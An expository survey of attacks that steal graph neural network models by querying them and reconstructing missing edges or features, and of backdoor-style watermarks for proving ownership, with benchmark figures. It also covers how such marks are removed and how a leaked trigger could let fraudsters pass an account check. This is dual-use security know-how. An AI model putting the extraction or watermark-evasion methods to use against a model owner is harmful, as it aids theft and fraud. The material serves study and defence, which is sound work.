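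These disagreements arise in cases like the three-paper example at the start, where paper 1's label flipped because paper 2's words changed. An attacker who cannot see the link between them has a paper full of biology words labelled physics, and invented edges are unlikely to recover the link that explains the label. Most labels do not depend on one particular neighbour, so averaging over papers of the same kind is enough to predict them, and invented edges allow this nearly as well as real ones. The ordinary network cannot average over other papers, which is probably why it falls so far behind on Cora.

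So missing edges matter little to a thief who wants a working product, but they matter more to one who wants an exact replica, for example to practise attacks before using them on the original.

### Sending invented edges to the service

In Attack-1, the target labels a node using real edges that the attacker cannot see. On an inductive service, the customer supplies the edges too, so the attacker in Shen and colleagues' work builds a graph and sends it with the query. The target then computes its answer from the invented edges. Even if none of them match real relationships, the attacker has the complete input behind every answer.

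To build the graph, Shen and colleagues use IDGL, a framework by Chen and colleagues that refines a nearest-neighbour graph during training. The attacker first joins each node to its 24 most similar nodes. A two-layer GraphSAGE network trains on this graph and produces an embedding for each node, which is a list of numbers that summarises the node and its surroundings. The attacker then compares embeddings instead of raw features, weighting each number by a learned amount, and keeps an edge only where the similarity exceeds 0.99. The network trains on the new graph, and the process repeats. Training reduces both classification errors and a penalty that controls how dense, connected and smooth the graph is.

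A cutoff of 0.99 would leave the four papers above with no edges, since the highest similarity between any two of them is 0.89. The cutoff works on embeddings because training pushes nodes with the same label towards nearly identical embeddings. The final graph may contain none of the edges it started with.

Shen and colleagues consider three kinds of response from the service: an embedding of 64, 128 or 256 numbers for each node, a probability for each label, or a t-SNE projection. The projection reduces each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map and is normally used to visualize data. The attacker trains the surrogate the same way in all three cases. Its first part, a graph neural network, learns to reproduce whatever the service returned. The attacker then freezes this part and trains a small classifier to turn its output into labels.

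When the target and surrogate were both GraphSAGE models and the target returned probabilities, fidelity without the real edges ranged from 0.2 points lower to 1.9 points higher than with them across the six test graphs. When the target returned the t-SNE map instead, fidelity still ranged from 71% to 95%. Shen and colleagues suggest that invented edges can work better than real ones because real graphs are noisy and incomplete, while IDGL fits its graph to the classification task.

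They also tested whether refining the graph helps. On Citeseer Full, a larger version of CiteSeer with 4,230 papers, the surrogate's accuracy was 87.9% with the refined graph, 73.7% with a plain nearest-neighbour graph and 41.1% with random edges. The gain over the nearest-neighbour graph may be partly due to density. Both simpler graphs had an average of 24 neighbours per paper, about ten times as many as the real graph, and averaging over so many papers blurs the differences between them.

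A more serious reservation is that Shen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the correct label of every query node, and both IDGL and the final classifier train on these labels. The query nodes were 30% of each graph, while the owner trained on 20%. An attacker with that many correct labels could train a competing model without stealing anything, so the surrogate's high accuracy is weak evidence of theft. Its fidelity is more informative, but two models that are both usually right will agree on most nodes even if neither was copied from the other.

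### Getting more from each answer

In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues kept the IDGL reconstruction but changed how the surrogate learns. The earlier attack only trains the surrogate's output for each node to be close to the target's output for that node. The new attack uses contrastive training, which also pushes the surrogate's output for a node away from both models' outputs for other nodes.

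Let xᵢ be the target's answer for node i and yᵢ the surrogate's output, after a small network has mapped both into the same space. Let c be cosine similarity and τ a constant that sets how sharply the score reacts to differences. Training maximises the average over all nodes of

ℓᵢ = log( exp(c(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / [ Σₖ exp(c(xᵢ, yₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(c(yᵢ, yₖ)/τ) ] )

together with the same expression with x and y exchanged. Take two nodes and τ = 0.5. Suppose y₁ has a similarity of 0.9 to x₁, while y₂ has a similarity of 0.1 to x₁ and 0.2 to y₁. The fraction inside the logarithm for node 1 is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22 + 1.49) = 0.69. Now suppose the surrogate gives both nodes the same output, still with a similarity of 0.9 to x₁. The match for node 1 is as good as before, but the fraction drops to 6.05/(6.05 + 6.05 + 7.39) = 0.31. Each answer therefore teaches the surrogate about every node in the graph, and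 not just about the one it belongs to.

The attacker also trains the surrogate on altered copies of the query graph, with some features hidden and some edges dropped or changed, while keeping the target's answers the same. Another alteration mainly affects the graph's high-frequency components, which are the differences between neighbouring nodes, and leaves its broad communities mostly intact. The altered copies go only to the attacker's own model, so they require no extra queries. On Citeseer Full, the attack matched the best earlier surrogate with half the queries when the service returned embeddings or probabilities. When the service returned t-SNE maps, the attack often needed nearly as many queries as the earlier surrogate. The same group's later backbone attack, in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, reduces the number of queries further.

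Podhajski and colleagues also found that Shen and colleagues' published code drew its test nodes from the whole dataset, including some already used to train or query the target. They reran Shen and colleagues' attack with separate test nodes. The table gives fidelity in percent when the target is a GIN (a design that adds up neighbours' features instead of averaging them), the surrogate is a GraphSAGE model and the target answers queries with probabilities. Amazon is the graph that the benchmark calls Photo.

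| Graph | Shen, as published: real edges | Invented | Shen, rerun: real edges | Invented | Contrastive: real edges | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 79.9 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| PubMed | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| Citeseer Full | 80.6 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Amazon | 77.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 58.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 |

In the rerun, the older attack lost nine points on PubMed and more than 21 on Amazon when edges were missing, compared with almost no loss in the published figures. On the other two graphs, it still did better with invented edges than with real ones. The contrastive attack lost at most four points. Both attacks invented edges in the same way, so much of the older attack's loss on PubMed and Amazon must have come from how its surrogate learned.

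### When the features are missing

An attacker may instead know the edges but lack the node features, as on some social networks where connections are public and profiles are private. In Attack-2, Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole graph structure but no features, and can ask the service for the labels of specific nodes.

The attacker gives each node a made-up feature vector that only identifies it. Node 1 gets (1, 0, 0, …), node 2 gets (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, which makes the feature matrix X the identity matrix. The product ÂXW₀ in the first layer of the GCN then simplifies to ÂW₀. W₀ has one row per node instead of one per word, so the surrogate learns a separate vector for every node and mixes it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. On Cora with 16 hidden units, W₀ has 2,708 × 16 = 43,328 weights. The surrogate works only on the graph it trained on, because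 a new node has no row in W₀.

With edges alone, fidelity was 80.9% on Cora, 60.2% on CiteSeer and 72.8% on PubMed. On Cora, this was much higher than the 59.0% the ordinary network reached with features alone. On the other two graphs, it was about three points lower than with features alone. CiteSeer's papers have fewer than three links on average, so the graph gives the attacker little information.

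### When the attacker has a separate graph

An attacker may also have a shadow graph from the same domain as the target's graph. Wu and colleagues tested this by dividing each citation graph into communities and training the target on one group of them. The attacker got the rest, along with the true labels of some nodes.

Attack-3 trains a GCN on the shadow graph and uses it as the surrogate, without querying the target. The other three attacks also use the attacker's knowledge of the target's own graph, where about a tenth of the nodes are attack nodes. Attack-4 places the graph from Attack-0 beside the shadow graph, with no edges between them, and trains one surrogate on both. Attack-5 does the same with the reconstructed graph from Attack-1. Attack-6 cannot merge the graphs, because made-up identity vectors and real features have different lengths. It trains one model as in Attack-2 and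 another as in Attack-3, and a small third network combines their predictions.

| Attack | What the attacker knows besides the shadow graph | Cora: fidelity | CiteSeer: fidelity | PubMed: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-3 | Nothing | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Attack-4 | Features and edges | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Attack-5 | Features | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Attack-6 | Edges | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

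Attack-1's queries added very little. Attack-3 never queried the target, but its model agreed with the target on 79% of Cora's test nodes because both had learned the same task from similar data. This gives a rough baseline for judging fidelity. Attack-1 reached 82.5% on Cora, only 3.5 points higher. The comparison is inexact because the two attacks faced different targets, but the gap is also about four points on CiteSeer and PubMed. Attack-0's 89.6% is much better evidence of copying.

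### Inventing the whole graph

*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that generates its own queries, so the attacker needs no features, edges or shadow graph. The attack works only if the service accepts outside graphs and returns at least a label for each node.

A feature generator network turns random noise into features for 250 invented nodes, and a second generator supplies the edges. One version of the second generator joins nodes whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.1. The other gives every possible edge its own trainable number, and prepares these numbers by hiding some of the features and learning to restore them from neighbouring nodes. The attacker sends the graph to the target and trains the surrogate on the labels it returns.

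The generator and the surrogate then train in turn. The surrogate learns to agree with the target, and the generator learns to produce graphs on which the two disagree, because the surrogate learns nothing from graphs on which they already agree. The target's internals are hidden, so the attacker cannot directly calculate which changes to a graph would increase the disagreement. Zhuang and colleagues tried three solutions. The first estimates the effect of a change by altering the graph slightly and querying the target again. The second uses the surrogate in place of the target. The third trains two surrogates and looks for graphs on which they disagree, since at least one must then differ from the target.

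The table gives the fidelity of the first version against a GCN. Computers here is a slightly smaller version of the benchmark's graph.

| Queries | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 92.8% | 97.9% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Random graphs, untrained generator | 81.8% | 76.5% | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| Generated features, self-loops only | 93.6% | 89.6% | 80.7% | 82.3% |
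| Generated features and trained edges | 94.0% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 81.0% |

In the third row, where nodes have only self-loops, the attack came within about two points of the version with trained edges on three of the four graphs, and on OGBN-Arxiv it did slightly better. Only PubMed showed a clear benefit from edges, and that benefit disappeared when the target was a GAT. The attack's success evidently comes mostly from the feature generator, although Zhuang and colleagues credit varied graph structures for the success of their best version. DeFazio and Ramesh rejected nodes with only a self-loop as too suspicious, but this shortcut works well if nobody is monitoring the queries.

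An owner who monitors queries has a good chance of noticing the attack. It makes 100 queries of 250 nodes each, so the service returns at least 25,000 labels, far more than the number of papers in Cora. The invented features also range from −1 to 1, whereas real word features are never negative. A simple input check would reject them, although an attacker could adapt the generator to pass it.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that attacks of this kind work under a common protocol. Averaged over the seven homophilic graphs and all budgets, their three versions reached 88%, 73% and 90% fidelity, while Attack-0 with real data reached 84%. The attacks again did worse on Computers, where the three versions reached 56%, 28% and 82% at the largest budget.

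### Training a model to predict edges

Guan and colleagues (2024) proposed a third way to reconstruct a graph, which the benchmark lists as "Realistic". It trains a separate model whose only task is to predict edges. In PyGIP, the software library that contains the benchmark's attacks, the method has these steps:

1. The attacker queries some nodes and records their labels.
2. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of the features and lists candidate edges between queried and unqueried nodes.
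3. An edge predictor trains on the queried nodes and their labels. It takes the embeddings of two nodes and returns the probability that an edge joins them.
4. The attacker adds the candidates that the predictor considers likely.
5. The surrogate trains on the enlarged graph.

The default thresholds are 0.7 and 0.5, apparently for similarity and predicted probability respectively. Among the four papers, a threshold of 0.7 would make A–B, B–C and C–D candidate edges, and the predictor would then determine which to keep. Unlike a nearest-neighbour graph, this method adds nodes that the attacker never queried to the surrogate's training graph, so their features also contribute.

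We can use the benchmark to test directly whether this effort is worthwhile. Zhao and colleagues timed every attack at the largest budget on the same type of graphics processor. The table compares the edge predictor with Attack-0 when both have the real features and edges.

| Graph | Edge predictor: minutes | Attack-0: minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90 | 0.7 |
| CiteSeer | 111 | 0.7 |
| Photo | 248 | 0.8 |
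| CoauthorCS | 472 | 0.9 |
| PubMed | 529 | 1.2 |
| Computers | 840 | 2.2 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 976 | 1.4 |

The edge predictor took more than a hundred times as long as Attack-0 on every one of these graphs, and over sixteen hours on CoauthorPhysics. Ten of the other eleven attacks took less than seven minutes on every graph, and DeFazio and Ramesh's attack took at most 13 minutes.

It also produced worse copies. Its average fidelity over the seven graphs and all budgets was 76.7%, compared with 83.8% for Attack-0. It also trailed Attack-0 when the real edges were missing, by 77.4% to 84.7%, although reconstruction should help most in that case. On Cora without the real edges, its surrogate was 6 to 13 points less accurate than Attack-0's at every budget.

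On Computers, the results also depended heavily on chance. At the largest budget, fidelity averaged 67% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 45 points. Two very good runs and one failed run, such as 93%, 93% and 15%, would produce this spread. The target model was unstable on this graph, so the edge predictor may not be the only cause. An attacker could run the attack several times and keep the best result, but that would be slow at 14 hours per run.

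The benchmark may somewhat underestimate this attack. Guan and colleagues reported 72% fidelity on Cora with 35 queries, while Zhao and colleagues got 62% with about 50. By default, PyGIP also makes 15% of the target's labels wrong to imitate an imperfect service. If the benchmark left this setting on, the edge predictor was trained on worse labels than the other attacks were. Ten more points of fidelity would make the attack competitive with Attack-0, but would not justify a hundred times the computing time.

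Zhao and colleagues also conclude that strong attacks perform almost as well when either the edges or the features are withheld. The averages support this, and Attack-0 even gained a point without edges. But some of the results are too stable to be convincing. On Cora, Attack-1 has the same accuracy to the first decimal at all five budgets, whether it gets features and edges, features only or edges only. Because it builds its graph from features, it should not depend on real edges, but it should do worse without features. The withheld data probably still reached the attack in some form. Its running time is also suspicious, because it matches Attack-0's almost exactly on every graph, which is hard to reconcile with a search over hundreds of thousands of possible edges.

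The older experiments are therefore better evidence of how much fidelity an attacker loses when the edges are missing. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker lost three to nine points on a fixed graph. On services that accept the attacker's own edges, the contrastive attack lost at most four points in the comparison above. Keeping the edges secret therefore gives an owner little protection, and attackers gain little by using a compute-intensive edge predictor. These experiments all used citation, coauthor and co-purchase graphs, where linked nodes tend to be similar. In a heterophilic graph such as RomanEmpire, edges between similar words would be very different from the real ones, and an attacker who reconstructed the edges this way could lose much more fidelity.

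## Embedding a watermark with trigger inputs

Query limits and hidden edges do little to stop model theft, so owners have looked for ways to recognise a stolen copy afterwards. The oldest approach for graph models is to add triggers to the training data, so that the model learns a behaviour that secret inputs set off and ordinary inputs do not. Security researchers call this a backdoor. Attackers use backdoors to make a model fail, but an owner can plant one as evidence of theft.

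### A random graph as the trigger

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2020), in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks by Random Graphs*, presented the first watermark for graph neural networks. The owner generates a small random graph and trains the model on it together with the real data:

1. Choose the number of trigger nodes, n. The experiments used 10, 50 and 100.
2. Join each pair of trigger nodes with probability P_g, independently of every other pair.
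3. Start with a feature matrix full of zeros and set a randomly chosen share P_r of its entries to 1.
4. Give each trigger node a label drawn at random from the labels of the real task.
5. Train on both graphs.

With n = 50 nodes and edge and feature probabilities of 0.1, a trigger for Cora has about 122 of its 1,225 possible edges, and each node has about 143 ones among its 1,433 features. The owner can regenerate everything from a secret key. The labels can also carry a message. Each label is one of seven, so it encodes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and ten nodes encode about 28 bits.

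Zhao, Wu and Zhang tested 27 combinations of settings on a two-layer GraphSAGE model with 128 units per layer:

| | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the mark | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy with the mark | 0.825 to 0.843 | 0.839 to 0.851 |
| Trigger labels matched by unmarked models | 8% to 18% | 28% to 35% |

Watermarking lowered accuracy in 22 of the 27 combinations on Cora and in all 27 on PubMed, but never by more than 2.3 points. Unmarked models matched the secret labels about as often as random guessing would, or one time in seven on Cora and one in three on PubMed.

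The settings mattered more for the watermark itself. Trigger graphs were harder to learn when they were larger or had more edges. When P_g was zero, the trigger was a set of isolated nodes, and in most cases the model reproduced every secret label.

Edges between trigger nodes make their labels harder to learn. This version of GraphSAGE averages each node's features with those of its neighbours. If two trigger nodes have only each other as neighbours, both averages are (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the model must give both nodes the same label. But the owner drew their labels at random, and on Cora two random labels differ six times out of seven. When they differ, one of the two checks fails however long the model trains. In a larger trigger graph the averages are not identical, but every edge still makes two nodes with unrelated labels look more alike. GraphSAGE also samples only five neighbours per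 node here, so its prediction for a trigger node with more than five neighbours can change from one query to the next.

The share of ones, P_r, has a similar effect. For trigger graphs with edges, verification kept falling as P_r rose, although Zhao, Wu and Zhang had expected learning to be hardest at P_r = 0.5, where the features are most random. They attribute the decline to graph models learning differently from zeros and ones. A simpler explanation is that two random feature rows have an expected cosine similarity of about P_r, so the trigger nodes are nearly unrelated at P_r = 0.1 and nearly the same at 0.9.

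The best settings are therefore a few dozen nodes at most, no edges and few ones in the node features. But as the GCN formula showed earlier, the network processes a node without edges as an ordinary classifier would, so the model learns this watermark from features alone. This is the method already used for images, where the owner trains the model to memorise a set of odd inputs.

Odd inputs are also easy to spot. A Cora paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 words on average, while a trigger node at P_r = 0.1 contains 143. A thief who runs a service on the stolen model could refuse any isolated node with more than 100 words. This would affect few honest customers.

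### A pattern of feature values as the trigger

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2021) keeps the real graph and changes some of its nodes. The owner picks a share r of the training nodes, overwrites the same l features in each with a fixed value between 0 and 1, and changes their labels to a single target label. The model has to learn only that this pattern means the target label, instead of learning a separate random label for every trigger node.

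This makes a large trigger set easier to learn. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the random graph's verification rate fell to 79% on Cora and 38% on CiteSeer as the trigger set grew, while the feature pattern's rate rose to 100% on both. However, the pattern only shows that a mark is present. *WGLE* (2025), a later proposal for watermarks that carry several bits, argues that with backdoor methods, an owner who distributes many copies needs a different trigger graph for each and must send all of them to a suspect model to find out which copy leaked. With 1,000 copies and 50 trigger nodes each, that would take 50,000 node queries. This criticism applies less to the random graph, because the owner could reuse the same trigger nodes and give each copy a different sequence of labels.

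Xu and colleagues chose r = 0.15, with l = 20 for GCN and GAT and l = 35 for GraphSAGE. Verification rose steeply as r went from 0.01 to 0.1 and only slightly after that. For GCN and GAT, patterns longer than 20 features brought no clear gain in verification and noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary nodes. GraphSAGE needed the longer pattern but tolerated it better. The results with the chosen settings, in percent, were:

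| Graph | Network | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark | Verification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 87.2 | 86.8 | 97.6 |
| Cora | GAT | 87.9 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 84.0 | 83.9 | 97.2 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 78.7 | 78.2 | 98.1 |
| CiteSeer | GAT | 80.3 | 79.6 | 97.7 |
| CiteSeer | GraphSAGE | 75.1 | 75.0 | 99.2 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point in every case. The verification rates are less impressive than they look, because the owner's checks reuse the nodes that carried the pattern during training. A rate of 98% shows that the model has memorized those nodes, but not how it classifies unseen nodes with the same pattern.

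Unlike a random trigger graph, the feature pattern also suits transductive models. These models depend on a fixed graph, which adding a trigger graph would change. Overwriting features leaves every node and edge in place.

An owner can easily embed the watermark in a transductive model but may still have no way to test for it. If the suspect service accepts only a node's name and looks up the features itself, the owner cannot feed the trigger pattern to the model.

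### One embedding on Cora from start to finish

Suppose an owner wants to watermark a GCN for Cora using Xu and colleagues' settings. They first train the model normally on 20% of the nodes, or about 542 papers.

The owner then picks the target label. Cora's rarest topic, with only 180 papers, is a sensible choice because an unmarked model will seldom predict it by accident. The owner randomly draws 0.15 · 542 ≈ 81 of the training papers with other labels.

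Next the owner picks 20 of the 1,433 word positions. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible choices, so nobody will find the pattern by trying combinations. In each of the 81 papers, the owner sets these 20 entries to 0.99, the default in PyGIP. This changes 1,620 entries, or 0.04% of the feature matrix. The change to each paper is large, because it adds 20 values close to 1 to an average of 18 real words.

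Training then continues on both the marked papers and the ordinary ones. The loss for a paper is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the paper's label in the training data. If a marked paper starts with p = 0.02 for the target label, its loss is 3.9, far more than that of an ordinary paper the model already labels correctly. Training therefore changes the weights mainly to fit the pattern. Once p reaches 0.97, the loss is 0.03.

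The marked papers also affect the papers around them. In a part of the graph where every node has five edges, counting its self-loop, and there are no other short cycles, every nonzero entry of Â is 1/5. If we ignore ReLU, two layers multiply the features by Â². A marked paper keeps 5 · (1/5)² = 0.20 of its own pattern, each of its neighbours receives 2 · (1/5)² = 0.08, and a paper two steps away receives 0.04. Summed over 20 features of 0.99, these fractions give about 4.0, 1.6 and 0.8.

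The model must therefore give the target label at a strength of 4.0 and the true label at 1.6. With about 16 papers in each two-step neighbourhood, the 81 marked papers could spread traces of the pattern to up to 1,300 papers, nearly half of Cora. Image models avoid this problem because a pattern in one picture doesn't spread to others.

Finally, the owner tests the model, which gives the target label to 79 of the 81 marked papers at the published rate of 97.6%. Accuracy falls from 87.2% to 86.8%, or about eight more mistakes if all 2,166 remaining papers are used for testing. Ten GCNs without a watermark gave the target label to between 0.2% and 6.3% of their marked papers, averaging 2.8%, or about two papers in 81. The owner keeps a secret record of the 81 papers, the 20 positions, the value 0.99 and the target label.

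### Trying to remove the mark

A thief who gets the model's weights, for example from an employee, can try to remove the watermark by changing the weights. The thief can fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on new data, prune it by setting the smallest weights to zero, or do both, which is called fine-pruning.

Fine-tuning hardly affected either design. Zhao, Wu and Zhang continued training for 30 epochs with the training data and 30% of the test set. With ten isolated trigger nodes, the verification rate was still 100% on both Cora and PubMed. With 100 nodes, it was 97% on Cora and 84% on PubMed, so the smaller trigger was also more durable. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only their GraphSAGE models, because they consider the method impractical for transductive models, and found verification rates of 98.5% on Cora and 99.5% on CiteSeer.

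Pruning had more effect, at least on GraphSAGE. Zhao, Wu and Zhang recovered their mark almost perfectly after removing half of the weights. The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for the feature pattern on Cora, in percent:

| Weights removed | GCN: accuracy | GCN: verification | GraphSAGE: accuracy | GraphSAGE: verification | Fine-pruned GraphSAGE: accuracy | Fine-pruned GraphSAGE: verification |
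|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.6 | 97.4 | 82.4 | 98.1 | 83.3 | 99.1 |
| 70% | 82.5 | 96.7 | 80.4 | 71.5 | 83.1 | 69.2 |
| 80% | 82.4 | 96.4 | 78.2 | 42.5 | 71.7 | 36.2 |
| 90% | 82.2 | 90.6 | 72.0 | 34.6 | 64.9 | 26.7 |

The GCN's watermark survived the removal of 90% of the weights. Removing 80% of GraphSAGE's weights brought verification below the 48% that Xu and colleagues require for a claim of ownership, and lowered accuracy by less than six points, a loss some thieves would accept. Their conclusion that a thief can remove the watermark only by giving up considerable accuracy is therefore slightly optimistic for GraphSAGE.

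The watermark's more serious weakness is its vulnerability to random feature subsampling, which requires no change to the model's weights. Before answering a query, the service keeps a random share of each node's features, sets the rest to zero and records the label the model predicts. It repeats this several times and returns the most common label. Xu and colleagues found that verification dropped sharply as the share became smaller, while accuracy on ordinary nodes stayed close to that of an unmarked model. They acknowledge that the method defeats their watermark for node classification.

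The Cora example suggests that the pattern becomes too weak to trigger the watermark. If the service keeps 20% of the features, on average four of the 20 pattern features remain, and the pattern's strength at a marked paper drops from 4.0 to 0.8. In training, the model kept the true label for neighbours where the pattern was twice as strong as that. The topic of an ordinary paper is easier to recover because many different words in the paper and its neighbours indicate it.

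These tests provide little evidence about whether a watermark survives model extraction. Xu and colleagues attribute the good results for fine-tuning to the rarity of triggers in the new data, which means nothing there contradicts the backdoor. But that rarity hurts the owner when a thief trains a surrogate on the target's answers, because a surrogate that never meets a trigger has little reason to learn its label. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) points out that fine-tuning, pruning and distillation all use only data from the ordinary task, whereas the triggers lie outside it. Xu and colleagues did, however, find the watermark in models they had distilled.

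### Triggers that resemble real nodes

*An Imperceptible and Owner-unique Watermarking Method for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) addresses two problems that the earlier designs leave open. One is evasion, where a thief's service recognises a trigger and answers it differently from other queries. The other is fraudulent claims of ownership. Anyone can generate a random graph, query a model for its labels and present those labels as a secret watermark, which the model will match perfectly.

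Their solution is to let a second network, the generator, design the trigger. It should look like real data, contain the owner's identity and still produce the target label. What counts as a good trigger depends on the classifier, and the classifier changes as it learns the trigger. The method therefore solves two nested problems, which is called bi-level optimisation. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, it looks for

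min over φ of L_gen(θ*(φ), φ), where θ*(φ) = argmin over θ of L_embed(θ, φ)

The inner problem trains the classifier on the real and trigger data for a given generator. The outer problem improves the generator, given the classifier that results. The documentation of PyGIP describes one implementation:

1. Train a clean model and select real nodes with various labels that it classifies with high confidence.
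2. Feed the features of these nodes to the generator, which returns features for 50 trigger nodes and a probability for each of the 1,225 possible edges between them.
3. Connect the trigger nodes to the selected real nodes.
4. Train the classifier on the combined graph for five rounds.
5. Update the generator and return to step 2, for 50 repetitions in total.

The generator's loss has three parts:

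L_gen = ε₁ L_similar + ε₂ L_owner + ε₃ L_trigger

The first part is small when the trigger's features have a high cosine similarity to those of the selected real nodes. The second is small when the features encode the owner's identity, and the third when the classifier gives the trigger nodes the target label. The default weights are apparently 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 and the first part is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the generator encodes the owner's identity with 90% confidence and the classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.6, the other parts are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The weighted total is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.51 = 0.76, and most of it comes from the third part.

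These aims conflict. The more a trigger resembles real nodes, the harder it is for a thief to filter out, but the classifier must then give different labels to very similar inputs. This makes it more likely to misclassify real nodes than if the trigger were the random graph, whose nodes resemble nothing in the data. Zhang and colleagues report minimal impact on the primary task in tests with two datasets and three kinds of network. For a GCN on Cora, accuracy fell from 83.74% to 83.40%.

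### Results on the defended model in the 2026 benchmark

The figures so far come from each method's inventors, who chose the settings and data splits. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues used one fixed configuration per method across all graphs. The table shows the results on the defended model, before any theft. All values except the range of times are medians over the seven homophilic graphs other than OGBN-Arxiv.

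| Trigger | Verification rate | Accuracy lost (points) | Time | Range of times | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 72% | 3.93 | 35 s | 22 to 57 s | 0.09 GB |
| Feature pattern | 100% | 3.27 | 2 s | 1.9 to 3.9 s | 0.16 GB |
| Imperceptible trigger | 100% | 1.65 | 676 s | 196 to 950 s | 2.30 GB |

The feature pattern verified perfectly on all seven graphs and took seconds to embed. Zhao and colleagues consider it the best balance between protection and usefulness, which is reasonable as long as nobody has stolen the model. (The benchmark's fourth watermark, which its designers built to survive extraction, had a median verification rate of only 22% on the defended model.)

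However, the feature pattern reduced accuracy by more than three times as much as Xu and colleagues had found. One reason may be that the benchmark's GCN is small, with 16 hidden units. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model with little spare capacity must give up some of the capacity it uses for its main task. Another reason may be the small number of labels. The benchmark marks 1% of nodes, which would be 27 papers on Cora if the 1% is of all nodes, while the standard split has only 140 labelled training papers.

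The 72% for the random graph probably understates how well the method works. PyGIP connects trigger nodes with a probability of 0.2 by default, and the only setting of their own that Zhao and colleagues list is the number of trigger nodes. If they kept the default, they used the kind of trigger graph that Zhao, Wu and Zhang had found hard to learn, and isolated nodes would very likely have verified better.

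The imperceptible trigger had the smallest median loss, but its results varied widely, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the graphs) of 6.28 points, compared with 2.87 for the feature pattern. On Cora, accuracy was 71.9% with the mark and 79.4% without it, a loss of 7.5 points, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported a loss of 0.3. Zhao and colleagues blame the fixed settings and the smaller undefended network, which had 16 hidden units, compared with 128 in the marked model.

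It is also unclear how much of the original method the benchmark covers. PyGIP contains two versions, and the benchmark's description matches the simpler one. That version's documented functions include the bi-level optimisation but no separate loss for the owner's identity. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that such triggers can verify the watermark on the defended model, but not that they identify a particular owner.

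On Cora, embedding took eleven minutes, 360 times as long as embedding the feature pattern, but the owner has to do it only once per model. For graphs of this size, the lost accuracy is a bigger drawback than the time.

### What a backdoor means for the owner's customers

Besides lowering accuracy, the watermark exposes customers to a security risk, because the backdoor works for anyone who knows the trigger. Suppose a bank buys access to a model that labels accounts in a payment network as legitimate or fraudulent, and the owner has used a feature pattern with "legitimate" as the target label. A criminal who learns the 20 values and can get them into an account's profile has a good chance of passing the check. The bank would see normal accuracy in its own tests, because ordinary accounts do not contain the pattern.

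The secret can leak from the owner, and the ownership test also reveals it. To check a suspect service, the owner sends it the triggers, and the suspect can record every query. Twenty features with the same unusual value in 81 nodes are easy to find in that record. A thief could then use the pattern against the owner's customers, whose models still contain it. After running the test, the owner should therefore treat the trigger as public and plan to replace the model.

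An attacker may not need the secret. *Reliable Model Watermarking*, a study of neural networks in general, finds that watermarks of this type create shortcuts in the model. An attacker who searches for small changes that cause wrong answers succeeds much more often than on an unmarked model. This is true even when the triggers have random labels, so training the model to memorise unrelated nodes instead of one pattern does not avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs triggers from a model, because they assume that a thief lacks enough data and that the method fails on large triggers. The first assumption might not hold for a bank's customers, who could have more data.

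Graphs add a risk because the pattern's effect spreads along edges. In the Cora example, one marked neighbour gave a node a strength of 1.6. Three would give it 4.8, more than a marked node's own 4.0. By this arithmetic, an attacker who opened three accounts with the pattern and sent payments from them to someone else's account might change that account's label without touching its profile.

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* raises a related objection to any change to the training data. The misclassifications that the backdoor relies on can make ownership ambiguous, and someone can disrupt the backdoor by poisoning the training data.

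An owner who still wants a trigger can limit the damage by choosing the target label carefully. If the pattern makes the model predict "fraudulent", criminals gain nothing by adding it to their own accounts. But they could still use neighbouring accounts that carry the pattern to get an honest customer's account blocked.

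## Embedding a watermark without trigger labels

A trigger relies on deliberate mistakes by the model, which other people can exploit. *WGLE* tested this risk on six graphs by adding a feature-pattern trigger to nodes outside the target class, and between 83% and 100% of them got the target label. A feature pattern also carries only a yes-or-no message, and anyone can dispute the owner's claim by presenting their own triggers, such as inputs that the model happens to mislabel.

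The watermarks in this section do not require wrong labels. WGLE, the most developed of them for node classification, hides a message in how similar the predictions for linked nodes are.

### One bit on each edge

WGLE relies on a number called the layer-wise distance difference on an edge, or LDDE. For an edge between nodes u and v it is

LDDE(u, v) = cos(ỹᵤ, ỹᵥ) − cos(xᵤ, xᵥ)

where cos is cosine similarity, x is a node's features and ỹ is a rescaled version of the model's prediction for it. Despite the name, both terms are similarities. The LDDE is positive if the two predictions are more alike than the two sets of features, and this counts as a 1. A negative LDDE counts as a 0. Its size carries no information, but a value far from zero is harder to flip by accident.

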